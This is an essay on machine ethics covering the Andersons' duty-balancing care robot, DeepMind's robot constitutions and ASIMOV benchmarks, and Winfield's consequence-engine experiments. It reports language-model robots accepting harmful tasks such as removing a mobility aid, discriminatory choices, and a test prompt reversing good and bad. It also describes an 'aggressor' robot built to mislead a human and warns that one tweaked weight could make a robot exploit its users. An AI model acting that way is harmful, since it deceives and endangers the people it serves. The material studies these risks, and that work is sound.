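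A program infers the robot's ethical principle from descriptions of particular cases and human verdicts on which decision was ethically correct in each. It uses inductive logic, a method of finding general rules that fit a set of examples, to find a principle that matches these verdicts. This happens while engineers are designing the software, and the robot then applies the finished principle without revising it at work.

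The Andersons' first test was a robot that reminds patients to take medicine and tells an overseer, usually a doctor, when they refuse. It has three duties: to make sure the patient benefits from the medicine, to prevent the harm that missing it could cause, and to respect the autonomy of the patient, whom the Andersons assume to be a competent adult. Reminding the patient too often or reporting to the doctor too early would violate that autonomy. The program inferred that the robot should challenge a refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare.

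The Andersons put this principle into Nao, a small humanoid robot from the French company Aldebaran Robotics. Nao can find the patient, bring the medicine, talk to the patient and send the doctor an email. The doctor enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm missing it could cause, how long that harm takes to occur, the greatest benefit of taking it, and how long until that benefit is gone. The robot uses these figures to calculate how far each duty is satisfied or violated as time passes.

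Suppose the scores run from +2, for a duty the robot fully satisfies, to −2, for one it severely violates. A patient refuses an antibiotic at 10:00. The doctor has entered a maximum harm of 2 and a maximum benefit of 1. If the harm and the loss of benefit grow steadily to these maximums over four hours, accepting the refusal for $t$ hours scores $-t/2$ on preventing harm and $-t/4$ on providing the benefit. Suppose also that a harm score of −1 counts as failing to prevent harm, and that the robot contacts the doctor at −1.5.

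| Time | Preventing harm | Providing the benefit | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 0 | 0 | Accepts the refusal |
| 11:00 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Leaves the patient alone |
| 12:00 | −1 | −0.5 | Reminds the patient |
| 13:00 | −1.5 | −0.75 | Emails the doctor if the patient still refuses |

If the medicine were a vitamin with a maximum benefit of 1 and no harm from missing it, the benefit score would never fall below −1, which is not a severe violation, so the robot would accept the refusal all day. A robot that considered only the patient's health would keep reminding him, because even a small benefit is better than none. The Andersons' principle treats health and autonomy separately and lets a competent adult turn down a small benefit. But it doesn't resolve the case of Mia, the injured alcoholic who asks her care robot for more drink, because the Andersons assume that the patient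 is competent, and Mia's competence when drunk is in doubt.

The same approach can handle a longer list of duties. The Andersons imagine a care robot called EthEl that starts the morning charging. When its battery is full, its duty to do good outweighs its duty to maintain itself, so it goes round offering help. If a distressed resident asks for a nurse, preventing harm comes first. Later, when the battery is low and nobody needs anything, it returns to its charger. The strength of EthEl's duty to maintain itself varies with the circumstances, whereas Asimov's laws always put self-protection last.

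However, people do much of the moral judging before the robot acts. Somebody chose the three duties, somebody else supplied the verdicts, and the doctor decides how bad a missed dose would be. If a patient refuses the tablets because they give him a rash that the doctor doesn't know about, the robot calculates with the wrong figures and keeps reminding him. More than one principle can also fit the same verdicts, and the program may infer one that gives the wrong answer in a new case.

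The Andersons hope that a robot with a principle can deal with situations its designers didn't foresee. In their example, two residents want the television remote at the same time. The robot hands it to one and explains to the other that she watched her favourite programme the day before. That decision depends on fairness, which isn't among the three duties in the medicine test. The engineers would need to add a duty and collect new verdicts before the robot could make that decision.

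### Where ethicists disagree

Ethicists have never agreed on a general set of principles. The Andersons answer that a robot works in a limited area, and that most ethicists would agree about most of the situations it is likely to meet there. Where ethicists disagree, the Andersons think a machine shouldn't make autonomous decisions.

Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, object that deciding not to act is also a moral choice, as the debate over active and passive euthanasia shows. They add that society loses whatever good the machine could have done (self-driving cars, for example, might prevent accidents), and that a ban removes a reason to resolve the disagreement. Their objection is strongest when there is no time to ask anyone. If ethicists disagree about whether a robot may sprain an attacker's wrist, a robot that waits for instructions has in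 effect let the beating go on. The objection is weaker for the television remote, because the robot can fetch a member of staff and nobody suffers much in the meantime. The Andersons' rule therefore suits slow work with people nearby, which is most of what a robot in a care home does.

Tolmeijer and colleagues also surveyed what the field had built by 2020. They searched eight databases and related work and found 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines. Some machines start from a theory and apply it to cases, as a program for Asimov's laws would, while others learn from data. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki proposed in 2005 that a program could search the web for what people had considered acceptable, and Marcello Guarini suggested in 2006 training neural networks on existing cases. The Andersons' method combines the two approaches, since people choose the duties and the program learns how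 to balance them.

The field was less advanced than the number 48 suggests. A paper qualified for the survey if it described a system in enough detail for someone to build it, so some of the systems may never have run. They were also hard to classify by ethical theory. Two philosophers and a computer scientist sorted the papers, using consequence-based, duty-based and virtue-based ethics as the main types, and after several rounds they still disagreed about four. When Tolmeijer and colleagues sent their classifications to 45 of the systems' authors, 18 replied, and 12 of these proposed changes, mostly minor, or additional citations. Still, a philosopher may disagree with an engineer who calls a robot Kantian.

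### Robot constitutions

In 2009, roboticists said they did not build Asimov's laws into robots because the laws are in English, and asked how anyone could program that. Language models removed this obstacle, because an engineer can now put rules in English at the start of the text a model receives, and the model will take them into account when it answers. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind call a set of such rules a robot constitution.

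Most of the constitutions, or lists of rules, came from a process the researchers compare to nightmares. They started with ordinary pictures of homes and offices from cameras on robots and people. A model that handles both images and text generated ways to make each scene dangerous, such as adding a small child next to the robot or a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator changed the picture. The first model then produced several situations based on the new picture, good and bad instructions for each, and rules against the bad ones. One rule forbids the robot from pointing a running chainsaw at any living being. Another program merged thousands of rules into shorter lists, leaving out any that repeated or contradicted a rule already on the list. A model then generated cases in which a rule would go wrong and amended the rule to cover them, up to ten times.

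The researchers tested the results on ASIMOV, a benchmark, or standard set of test questions, that they created. Besides the altered pictures, it has questions based on injury reports from American hospitals and ethical dilemmas, some from science fiction. The model is given a situation, an instruction and a constitution, and has to classify the instruction as violating the constitution or not. Its score is the percentage of answers that match human judgements of whether the instruction is undesirable. In a second version, the prompt tells the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still to follow its constitution strictly. This tests how much the written rules guide the model when its own values are no help.

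| Rules | Length in characters | Normal test | Good and bad reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constitution | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws after ten amendments | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| "Good person" rule after one amendment | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules from science fiction after two amendments | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
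| 128 rules from pictures after ten amendments | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

In the normal test, the constitutions hardly matter. Asimov's laws improve on having no constitution by only 1.5 percentage points, and "Do no harm" scores 86.3 per cent. The model evidently learned most of what it needed before anyone gave it rules. Detailed rules make a bigger difference when the prompt reverses good and bad, because a model can recognise a breach of "do not leave the fenced area" without judging what is good. The very low score without a constitution is not a fair comparison, because the model had no rules to check and had to answer a different question, whether the instruction was undesirable. It was following the prompt when it reversed its answer.

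The amendments made Asimov's laws worse in both tests, although the researchers had introduced the process to deal with cases like the surgery. An exception written for one difficult case can apparently make a short rule less useful in the many easy ones. Other constitutions improved a lot. One list of 32 rules went from an average of 68.7 per cent to 80.6 per cent after five amendments.

Sermanet and colleagues don't recommend one constitution for all robots, since a factory may want a robot to freeze whenever a person comes near, which wouldn't work in a hospital. They want people to read and edit the rules for each place. One generated rule forbids the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision, which sounds silly but might suit some healthcare settings. But few people will check a constitution of nearly 300,000 characters, about the length of a short novel. The version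 with 32 rules scores only two points lower on average and is much easier to read.

### From judging an instruction to doing the right thing

A robot also has to notice danger in what it sees and allow for the limits of its own body. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tests this with ASIMOV-2.0, the second version of the benchmark. It has 319 written scenarios, 287 short videos and 164 pictures that each come with a physical limit. For example, the robot can lift 10 kilograms with one arm and 20 with both, and the model has to point to the objects in the picture that the robot can safely lift.

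The best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at that time identified the likely type of injury in written scenarios 92.3 per cent of the time on average. They did less well at judging how an action would change the risk, with a top score of 74 per cent. GPT-5's accuracy in recognising risks was 40 per cent lower on video than on text, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27 per cent lower. On the pictures, models broke the stated limits in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. They had been given the rules, but applying them meant estimating an object's weight from its appearance or recognising that it would twist out of the gripper.

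These are failures of perception and physical knowledge more than of ethics, but a robot that misjudges its own strength can drop a patient while following all its moral rules. Training reduces these failures. Every model did better with more time to reason before answering, and the models that Jindal and colleagues trained to reason about such limits did best.

Robots also have to refuse some orders, and the results on this are worse. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviews several tests in simulated homes. In SafeAgentBench (2024), robots controlled by language models rejected only 5 to 10 per cent of hazardous instructions. *AGENTSAFE* (2025) tested models that work with both pictures and text, using 8,100 instructions that follow the categories of Asimov's Three Laws. The models frequently failed to reject hazardous commands, and even some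 that were good at recognising what was in the room rejected almost none. In another test, IS-Bench, telling the model to reason about safety made it safer but made it finish fewer tasks.

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) asked four chatbots from December 2023 whether each task on a list for a robot was acceptable and how difficult it would be. The list included 31 harmful tasks, of which HuggingChat rated 10 acceptable, ChatGPT 8, Gemini 3 and Copilot 1. All four accepted an instruction to take away a person's mobility aid, which for many wheelchair users is like losing their legs. All four refused "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes.

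The researchers call a model unsafe if it fails once, just as an engineer would ground an aircraft if a critical part failed in its first tests. This is reasonable for a robot that will work alone among strangers. Their count of harmful tasks that a model rated feasible is less convincing, because stealing a wallet is feasible, and rating it that way doesn't imply approval. They also ran each test only once, and the models they tested are now far out of date. Some of the instructions are also ambiguous. Taking someone a photograph and asking for 200 dollars could be blackmail in an office but an ordinary sale in an art gallery.

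The same researchers tested for discrimination by comparing the probabilities a model assigned to a robot's options when the prompt described different people. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to blind and paralysed people as partners in factory work. It nearly always chose a person without a disability over a person with one to cook dinner, whatever the disability was. It also predicted a dirty office for a "Gypsy" but not for a "Romani" person, although English speakers use both words for the same people.

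A list of forbidden acts would miss the problem in these cases, because each order, such as asking one person to cook dinner, looks harmless on its own. The wrong appears only in the pattern of whom the robot asks. A robot with the rule "treat people equally" would have to compare its choices over many days to know whether it was following the rule. None of the tests of constitutions checks for this, because they cover only one instruction at a time.

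Google DeepMind released newer models for robots on 30 July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces a further benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic. It tests whether the model that plans a robot's work refuses unsafe requests from the model that moves the body, whether it can predict if a task is possible, and whether it asks a human for help when it is uncertain. Asking for help resembles the Andersons' rule, but it depends on the robot's own uncertainty rather than on disagreement among ethicists. It doesn't replace their rule, because a robot can be confident about a question on which ethicists disagree.

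Google DeepMind reports significant gains in following safety instructions. But its *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the official description of the planning model, tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare and transport. A hospital could not use it for the robot that carries medicine. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots after their release, calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient, because it tests how a model behaves and doesn't establish what a particular robot is authorised to do at a particular site, such as whether it may enter a hospital's intensive care unit.

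### Whether a robot knows the rule or only conforms to it

A bumper that stops a robot's motors conforms to the rule against injuring people, but nobody would say it knows the rule. We can partly test whether the Nao robot or a language model does more than conform by taking the rule away. Without its principle, Nao has no basis for deciding when to remind a patient. The principle is part of what produces its behaviour, so Nao is an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense. A language model judges most instructions about as well without a constitution as with one, so the written rule explains little of its normal behaviour.

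The model may still have the rule against harming people, learned from its training text. A good nurse would also behave much the same if she had never read the hospital's code of conduct, because she already knows what the code is meant to protect. But if the model has the rule in the way a nurse does, its verdict should depend on what happens to people, not on how somebody describes it. The shower-room instruction and the two words for Romani people are evidence that the models of 2023, at least, did not have it in that way.

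A model's explanations are weaker evidence that it understands its rules than they seem. In a live trial over a video call, Sermanet and colleagues showed a model a knife and a hand on a board and asked whether it could use the knife on the hand. It answered that this would violate its rule against harming living things, cited the correct entry and suggested removing the hand. In another trial, the same system objected to cutting a banana, citing a rule that also protected fragile items, although the purpose of protecting such items isn't to stop people from eating fruit. It also objected to cutting an egg as a living thing, which the researchers don't count as a simple mistake because people disagree about eating animals.

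Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, argue that existing tests of rule following and yes-or-no judgement don't adequately show whether a model understands the hazards around it. Their benchmark has 1,092 tasks about single moments and 540 about longer sequences of action. The longer sequences are useful because a robot can correctly say that a stove is dangerous and still leave the kitchen ten minutes later with the gas on.

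Some philosophers think that only a conscious being can understand a rule, however well a robot scores on a benchmark. But a robot can fall short of a nurse in ways that don't depend on consciousness. If a doctor accidentally enters zero for the harm and benefit of an insulin dose, Nao will keep accepting the patient's refusal, and its decision will follow correctly from its principle. A nurse who knew what the principle was for would call the doctor. A language model might well detect the mistake too, since it was trained on a great deal of text about insulin, but models of the same kind have identified objects as safe to lift just after being given the information that the robot couldn't lift them.

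## Robots that predict the consequences of their actions

Nao could decide when to remind a patient only because a doctor had entered what a missed dose would do and how soon. Most of what a robot does in a corridor comes with no such figures, so a robot meant to benefit others has to work out for itself what will happen to them before it moves. Alan Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built robots that do this by simulation. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) call the part that makes the predictions a consequence engine.

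### One cycle of the consequence engine

The engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller, which can work without it. It contains a simulator with models of the robot, the human and their surroundings. At the start of each cycle, the engine sets the simulator to the current positions of everyone and everything it tracks. It then simulates, one at a time, what each of the robot's possible next actions would do to the robot and the human. Another program turns the results into danger scores. A rule then selects among the actions, and the selection is sent back to the controller.

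Winfield and colleagues illustrate this with a robot and a human near a hole in the ground, with the human walking towards it. Their danger scale runs from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), and a slow collision scores 4.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the human |
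| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses the safest action for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action least dangerous to her. Her danger scores here are 10, 10, 4 and 10, so the robot turns right and bumps into her before she reaches the hole. Standing still would have avoided all danger to the robot, and a plain ban on hitting people would have ruled out the collision.

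The danger to the robot plays no part in this choice. If the danger to the robot from the collision were 7 instead of 4, the total danger to robot and human would be 11 for turning right and 10 for standing still, so minimising the total would mean letting the human fall. The robot would still turn right under the rule, and under the definition of ethical action as advantage to others, because both disregard the agent's own interests.

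Taken literally, though, the rule has a gap. When the human is standing well away from the hole and is in danger only if the robot turns right and hits her, her scores are 0, 0, 4 and 0. These aren't equal, so the rule allows every action that scores 0 for her, including driving straight into the hole. An engineer can easily add that the robot should pick whichever of these actions is safest for itself, and the robots in the experiments did have a penalty for driving into the hole.

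On Robohub, Winfield described the engine as a governor that rules out actions but doesn't choose them. The robot can therefore rescue someone only if the rescue is already on its list of possible actions. If its controller generates only routes to the robot's own destination, the robot will never get in someone's way to save her, even with a perfect simulator.

### The hole experiment

The experiment used e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. One, called A after Asimov, had a consequence engine. Another, called H, stood in for the human. The arena measured 220 by 180 centimetres and had a virtual hole of 60 by 60 centimetres. H couldn't detect the hole and drove straight at it. It would turn aside only if its infrared sensors picked up an obstacle.

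A relied on a tracking system for its own and H's position, and on a laptop to run the simulator, which already contained a map of the arena. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds of movement in the half-second between cycles. That was enough to test about 30 actions, looking 10 seconds ahead for each. Each action was a move to a point on a six-by-five grid around the hole and A's destination. Instead of the four scores in the table, the researchers used a formula that drew A towards its destination and, when the simulation showed H in danger, more strongly towards H.

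When A was alone, it drove round the hole every time. When H was heading for the hole, A left its route and drove into H's path. H's obstacle avoidance turned H aside, and A returned to its task. A rescued H in every run. A's forecasts were slightly wrong because they were based on H moving in a straight line at a constant speed, but A made a new forecast every half-second, and the errors shrank as A got closer.

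The researchers then added a second "human", H2, which started at the same distance from the hole as H. A rescued at least one of them in about 58 per cent of 33 runs and both in 9 per cent. That means it rescued both in 3 runs, only one in 16 and neither in 14. New Scientist, as quoted by Gizmodo, also gave the figure of 14 and attributed these failures to the robot "fretting over its decision".

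The engine starts afresh every half-second and keeps no record of what it chose before. If H and H2 are in equal danger, they draw A equally strongly, and A tries to reach both until it is too late to reach either. It is stuck between two equal forces, much like Speedy at the pool on Mercury, and is not worrying over the choice. The successes were mostly luck. The robots never started in exactly the same place or at exactly the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected the danger to one of them first and A set off towards that one. Occasionally it then had time to reach the other too.

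Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for breaking ties, because they thought such a rule should rest on ethics and not on engineering. This is a good reason not to program the robot to prefer children to adults, for example. But A could have saved somebody without ranking their lives. It could have picked one at random and stuck to that choice, which treats both alike. Since A always rescued H when H was the only one in danger, a robot that did this would probably have saved at least one in nearly all 33 runs instead of 19. Letting both fall is worse under almost any ethical theory, so the wavering was an engineering fault as well as an ethical puzzle.

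Winfield and colleagues don't claim that A is ethical in a sense that an ethicist would accept. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper was more favourable after reading their paper, as Winfield reports in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015). She thought that any plausible moral theory must give some weight to consequences, so the robot can take account of one kind of moral consideration, even if it can't choose the right action all things considered. Winfield himself calls the robot an "ethical zombie", because it has to follow its rules and can't justify its decisions afterwards. He still classes it as an explicit ethical agent in Moor's sense, which seems generous because the robot can stall when two people need help at once.

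### The shell game

Winfield and his colleague Dieter Vanderelst then moved the design to Nao, the humanoid robot that the Andersons had used. In Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, one Nao stands in for the human and another has an "ethical layer", which simulates a few actions and gives each a single score. The score counts the robot's own safety and any orders only if the human's predicted safety is above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. With this score, the robot stayed out of danger when it had no orders, walked into danger when ordered to, and disobeyed an order when it had to step between the "human" and a dangerous spot. The researchers chose the parameters of the safety scale arbitrarily, though they report that other values gave similar results.

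Vanderelst and Winfield also used the ethical layer to build robots that behave badly. Their paper *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016) describes a shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups and a player bets on where it is. The player has a robot called Walter, whose X-ray vision lets it point to the right cup. Walter could also take the winnings itself or point to the wrong cup.

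The laboratory version replaced the cups with two marked places on the floor, which served as buttons. The robot knew which button was correct, but the "human" didn't. About once a second, the robot considered doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing to either button. It used the human's direction of movement to predict where she was going. It assumed that she would always follow if it pointed, and that both would stop if they came within half a metre of each other.

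For each action, the robot scored the predicted result for the human and for itself with the same function:

$$q_j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(d_j - 0.25)}}$$

Here $j$ is either the human or the robot, and $d_j$ is the distance in metres between the place where $j$ ends up and the *wrong* button. The score is 0.08 on the wrong button, 0.5 at a distance of 25 centimetres, and almost 1 at a metre. One line of the program then combined the human's score $q_h$ and the robot's score $q_r$ into a total, $q$:

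- For a helper, $q = q_h$.
- For a competitor, $q = q_r$.
- For an aggressor, $q = -q_h$.

The robot carried out the action with the highest total, provided that the best and worst totals differed by more than 0.2.

For example, suppose the buttons are 1 metre apart and the robot is waiting 0.6 metres from each. The human is walking towards the wrong button, and the robot can reach either one before the human does.

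| Robot's action | Helper: $q_h$ | Competitor: $q_r$ | Aggressor: $-q_h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.08 | 0.97 | −0.08 |
| Point to the correct button | 1.00 | 0.97 | −1.00 |
| Point to the wrong button | 0.08 | 0.97 | −0.08 |
| Walk to the correct button | 0.08 | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Walk to the wrong button | 0.92 | 0.08 | −0.92 |

When the human is walking towards the wrong button, the helper points to the correct one and the competitor walks there itself. Three actions tie for the aggressor, because it only has to avoid correcting her mistake. In the experiment, it did nothing. When she is walking towards the correct button, doing nothing scores −1.00 for the aggressor and pointing to the wrong button scores −0.08, so it points to the wrong button. The aggressor also did this in the experiment, while the helper left her alone and the competitor got in her way.

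The last row shows a weakness in the score. If the robot stands on the wrong button, the human stops half a metre away without pressing anything, yet she scores 0.92, almost as much as if she had won. The score measures how far she is from losing, which only approximates what is good for her. This did no damage in an arena with two buttons, but a care robot with a similar score might rate staying in bed as best for a patient because she is unlikely to fall there.

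### What the changed line means for advantage to others

All three totals are versions of one formula:

$$q = w_h q_h + w_r q_r$$

The weights $(w_h, w_r)$ are (1, 0) for the helper, (0, 1) for the competitor and (−1, 0) for the aggressor. The helper's weights express the definition of ethical action as advantage to others, applied to a single other person. The definition can therefore be written in one line of code, at least for a game like this. The rest of the program is the same in all three robots.

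This is a problem for the idea that a robot acts ethically if it knows what to do and what not to do, because the aggressor knows as much as the helper. The aggressor has to know which button is good for the human in order to steer her away from it, and it would do less harm if it were worse at predicting her behaviour. A test of how well a robot understands people's interests can't distinguish the two robots, so engineers also have to find out what the robot does with that understanding.

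A robot has no use for money, so whatever the competitor wins goes to its owner, and Vanderelst and Winfield expect such robots to compete with people on behalf of those who programmed them. But the owner is also one of the "others" in the definition. If the robot takes £10 from the player and gives it to an equally rich owner, the gain and the loss sum to zero, so the action isn't to the advantage of others. If the programmer gives the owner a weight of 1.1 instead of 1, the sum is positive. A programmer can therefore make a robot that exploits its users by raising one weight slightly, without reversing a sign, and that change is much harder to notice than a robot that points to the wrong cup.

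The definition correctly classes the aggressor as unethical, so none of this refutes it. But including the definition in a program doesn't prevent someone from tampering with the program.

### Whether to build such robots at all

Vanderelst and Winfield drew different conclusions from the same experiments. In 2016 they still supported ethical robots and argued that preventing misuse was a job for law and governance. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *The dark side of ethical robots*, Winfield thought that the benefits far outweighed the risks. He suggested that a robot should need permission from a secure server before its ethical functions would work. He withdrew this position two years later in *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*. In the later version of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) conclude that the risks, even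 with strong governance, raise serious doubts about building ethical decision-making into real robots on which people's safety depends, such as driverless cars.

They worry about manufacturers who secretly program robots to exploit naive users, as Volkswagen cheated on its diesel emissions tests. They also worry that owners or support engineers will change the ethical settings, so they recommend robots without such settings. This would rule out the market that Bendel describes, in which buyers choose how their vacuum cleaner treats spiders. Most of all, they fear that hackers will alter the rules of an entire fleet of driverless cars and turn the cars into weapons. Any car can be hacked, but they argue that an explicitly ethical robot is uniquely vulnerable because a small number of rules determines its behaviour. Encryption and secure servers would not stop a determined attacker who had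 stolen the keys.

The experiments support only part of this argument. They show that someone who already has access to the program can change its values very easily, but not how hard it would be for a hacker to get that access. Leaving out the ethical layer may also help less than Vanderelst and Winfield think. Even without that layer, a driverless car has to predict where pedestrians will walk in order to avoid them, and an attacker who can rewrite its software could use those predictions to aim at them, though this might take more work if the car's caution is spread over many parts of the program.

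Human abilities can also be used for harm. A nurse who knows which dose of insulin will help a patient also knows which dose will kill him, but nobody proposes keeping this knowledge from nurses. Vanderelst and Winfield come close to this point when they write that true malice takes high intelligence and that probably only humans and great apes are capable of it. If an ability's potential for harm is a reason not to build a helpful robot, it also seems to be a reason not to educate people.

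The comparison is fair with respect to ability, but people's values are harder to change. A nurse's concern for her patients comes from her upbringing, her training and years of habit, and nobody can reverse it overnight. Bribing her does not corrupt the nurse on the next shift, whereas robots that run the same program may all change at once. Hospitals could reduce this risk by running different programs on different robots, or by keeping staff who can switch them off. Both would cost money, and neither would help with a weight that was wrong from the beginning.

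### Choices that people can check

Another response is to make a robot's choices easier to inspect. *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, including Winfield, 2019) presents a redesigned ethical layer. A new planner searches for a rescue only if all the ordinary actions would leave the human in danger. It calculates the earliest point on her path where the robot could intercept her and adds two points further along, so the controller no longer has to propose every possible place in the arena.

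The new layer also has no overall score. It compares actions by Asimov's laws in order, which the researchers use because the laws are simple and famous, not because they think them adequate. A threshold determines when two actions count as equal under a law. In most of the experiments, the human counted as safe enough at 1.5 metres from the danger. If one action would leave her 1.7 metres away and another 2.2 metres, both are safe enough, so the robot then checks which one obeys its orders. A robot with such a threshold would fetch the newspaper instead of staying parked. Somebody still has to choose the 1.5 metres, and Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that the robot's ethics lie partly in these numbers.

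An "ethical black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder, logs where everyone was, which actions the robot considered, how each one scored and which rule decided the outcome. In one demonstration, the human ordered the robot to go to a dangerous object while walking towards it herself. The robot disobeyed, stopped her, and then carried out the order. Anyone who found the robot in the wrong place midway could learn from the log that it had put the human's safety before the order. The robot reached her from the side because its forecast of walking times was inaccurate. Adding a rule that favoured arriving early and reducing the danger threshold let it step directly into her path, though closer to the danger.

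Bremner and colleagues also proved mathematically that the layer respects the order of the laws. They used a model checker, a program that searches every possible combination of inputs for one that leads to a forbidden choice. With two actions to choose from, the check took less than a minute for each law. With three, they stopped it after a week without a result. They then assumed that if the robot rates one action above a second and the second above a third, it also rates the first above the third. With this assumption, checking each law took 64 to 77 hours, and the check covered about 1.7 million states of the program. They consider three actions sufficient, although the robot compared five during its rescues.

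The proof covers what the robot chooses given its beliefs, but it doesn't show that those beliefs are true. A robot that mistakes a hole for a carpet can pass the check and still let someone fall in. An earlier attempt shows how much a model can differ from a real robot. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) set out to verify the original consequence engine. According to Bremner and colleagues, that work reduced the arena to a five-by-five grid, and one of its models gave probabilities very different from those in the experiments.

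The new design only partly solves the problem shown by the shell game. An inspector can find a reversed sign much more easily in the rules or the log than in a neural network. But a model checker tests a robot against whatever code of ethics someone supplies, so it could also certify that an aggressive robot always misleads. Someone who changes the rules after the inspection may be able to change the log too. The design also keeps ethical decisions in one small, readable module, which makes them easier to inspect but, if Vanderelst and Winfield are right, also easier to hack.

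### Outside the arena

All these experiments took place in predictable settings. The designers knew where the danger was, and the "human" always walked straight ahead and stopped or turned when the robot came close. A real visitor might step round the robot or trip over it. The aggressor in the shell game also relied on a "human" who believed it every time. A real player would probably stop listening after losing twice.

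These experiments show that a machine can predict harm to someone else and put itself at risk to prevent it. That was worth showing, since it might have required far more intelligence than an e-puck has. But the experiments can't show that the robot's values are good, because the designers chose those values and counted it as a success when the robot acted on them.

Robots now have broader ways of predicting consequences than a simulator with two moving dots. A language model trained on text about insulin, chainsaws and wet floors can make predictions about all of them. But in tests by Jindal and colleagues, models were weak at predicting how an action would change a risk, even though someone had already picked out the relevant facts in the written scenarios. A language model also doesn't run a simulation that engineers can replay and check, as Winfield's group could with theirs.

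Better prediction won't settle what to measure, either. Bremner and colleagues note that anything their robot takes into account has to be expressed as a number, and in the arena it measured danger as a distance in metres. For the patient relearning to button his shirt, the robot would need a number for how much he minds being helped, and he may not know how much he minds until the robot has started helping.

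## Whether one scientific ethics can apply to robots and humans

Winfield's group had to decide what was good for the "human" before its robots could help her. If a science could settle such questions, engineers could program its answers into robots, and people could live by them too. Comte and many others have wanted such a science, but they have meant different things by it.

A scientific ethics could be an explanation of why agents behave morally. The researchers who bred foraging robots gave this kind of explanation for why some populations came to share their food. It could also be a formal system for deriving moral verdicts, much as theorems are derived in geometry. Leibniz hoped for a system that would let philosophers settle their disagreements by calculation. Or it could derive duties from facts, so that anyone who knew enough about the world would also know what to do. Comte tried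 to derive duties from the historical growth of altruism.

An explanation gives a robot no instructions. A formal system or a derivation from facts would be more useful, if either could work.

### Hartman's formal science of value

In *La creación de una ética científica* (Hartman, 1955), the philosopher Robert Hartman sketched a formal system. He argued that physics is mathematics applied to natural events, while ethics has plenty of moral experience to work on but nothing that corresponds to mathematics. He called the missing part axiology, a general theory of value, and expected that applying it to different things would produce ethics, economics and aesthetics.

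The system starts by defining a thing as good if it has all the properties contained in the concept of its class. In an example Hartman took from the philosopher A. C. Ewing, a good thief has all the properties of a thief and therefore steals well. A thing is "fair" if it has some of the properties, "bad" if it lacks some, and "no good" if it has none. It is better than another member of its class if it has more of these properties. "It ought to be good" means that it would be better for it to be good.

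Suppose a hospital's concept of a delivery robot includes arriving on time, beeping before corners and stopping for people. A robot that does all three is good. One that never beeps is both fair and bad, which Hartman allows because a thing can have some of the properties and lack others. But a robot that never beeps and a robot that never stops for people each lack one property, so by this measure neither is better, even though the one that never stops is more likely to injure someone.

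An engineer could fix this by weighting the properties. Explaining where the concept comes from is harder. The hospital included stopping for people because it already thought that injuring them was wrong, and a gang could define a good getaway robot just as logically. Hartman accepts that a good thief may be a bad man, so he treats moral goodness separately. For him, a person is morally good if he matches his own description of himself. By this test, the aggressive robot from the shell game would be as good as the helpful one if each had an accurate description of its own program. Hartman could reply that a full description of a person has infinitely many properties, which no program contains. That would exclude robots from his ethics, but then nobody could check whether a sincere human crook had described himself fully.

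### From facts to duties

David Hume subtitled his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) an attempt to bring the experimental method into moral subjects. The same book contains the best-known objection to deriving duties from facts. Hume noticed that writers on morality describe how things are and then start to write about how they ought to be, without explaining how one follows from the other. For example, a blood test might help show that doubling a patient's insulin would kill him, but to conclude that a robot should not double it, we also need the premise that robots ought not to kill patients, which a blood test cannot establish.

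This matters for robots that learn their ethics from data. A program that searches the web for what people have considered acceptable will find that, at various times, this included slavery. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, uses Hume's point to argue that engineers must give a machine moral axioms and a way of reasoning from them. That seems right if the machine has to justify its conduct. But a robot that copies the moral judgments of decent people may still behave decently, as many children do without knowing any moral axioms.

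A definition might close the gap, because if "right" meant "to the advantage of others", facts about advantage would also be facts about what is right. The British philosopher G. E. Moore attacked definitions of this kind in *Principia Ethica* (1903). A nurse who knows that lifting a visitor would be to the advantage of others but would ruin her back can still sensibly ask whether it is right, whereas nobody who understands the word "bachelor" can sensibly ask whether bachelors are unmarried. Moore concluded from such open questions that "good" cannot be defined, and he called attempts to define it in natural terms the naturalistic fallacy. Hartman, who thought that his own definition avoided the fallacy, compared people who identify goodness with happiness or approval to alchemists, who could describe gold but never managed to make it.

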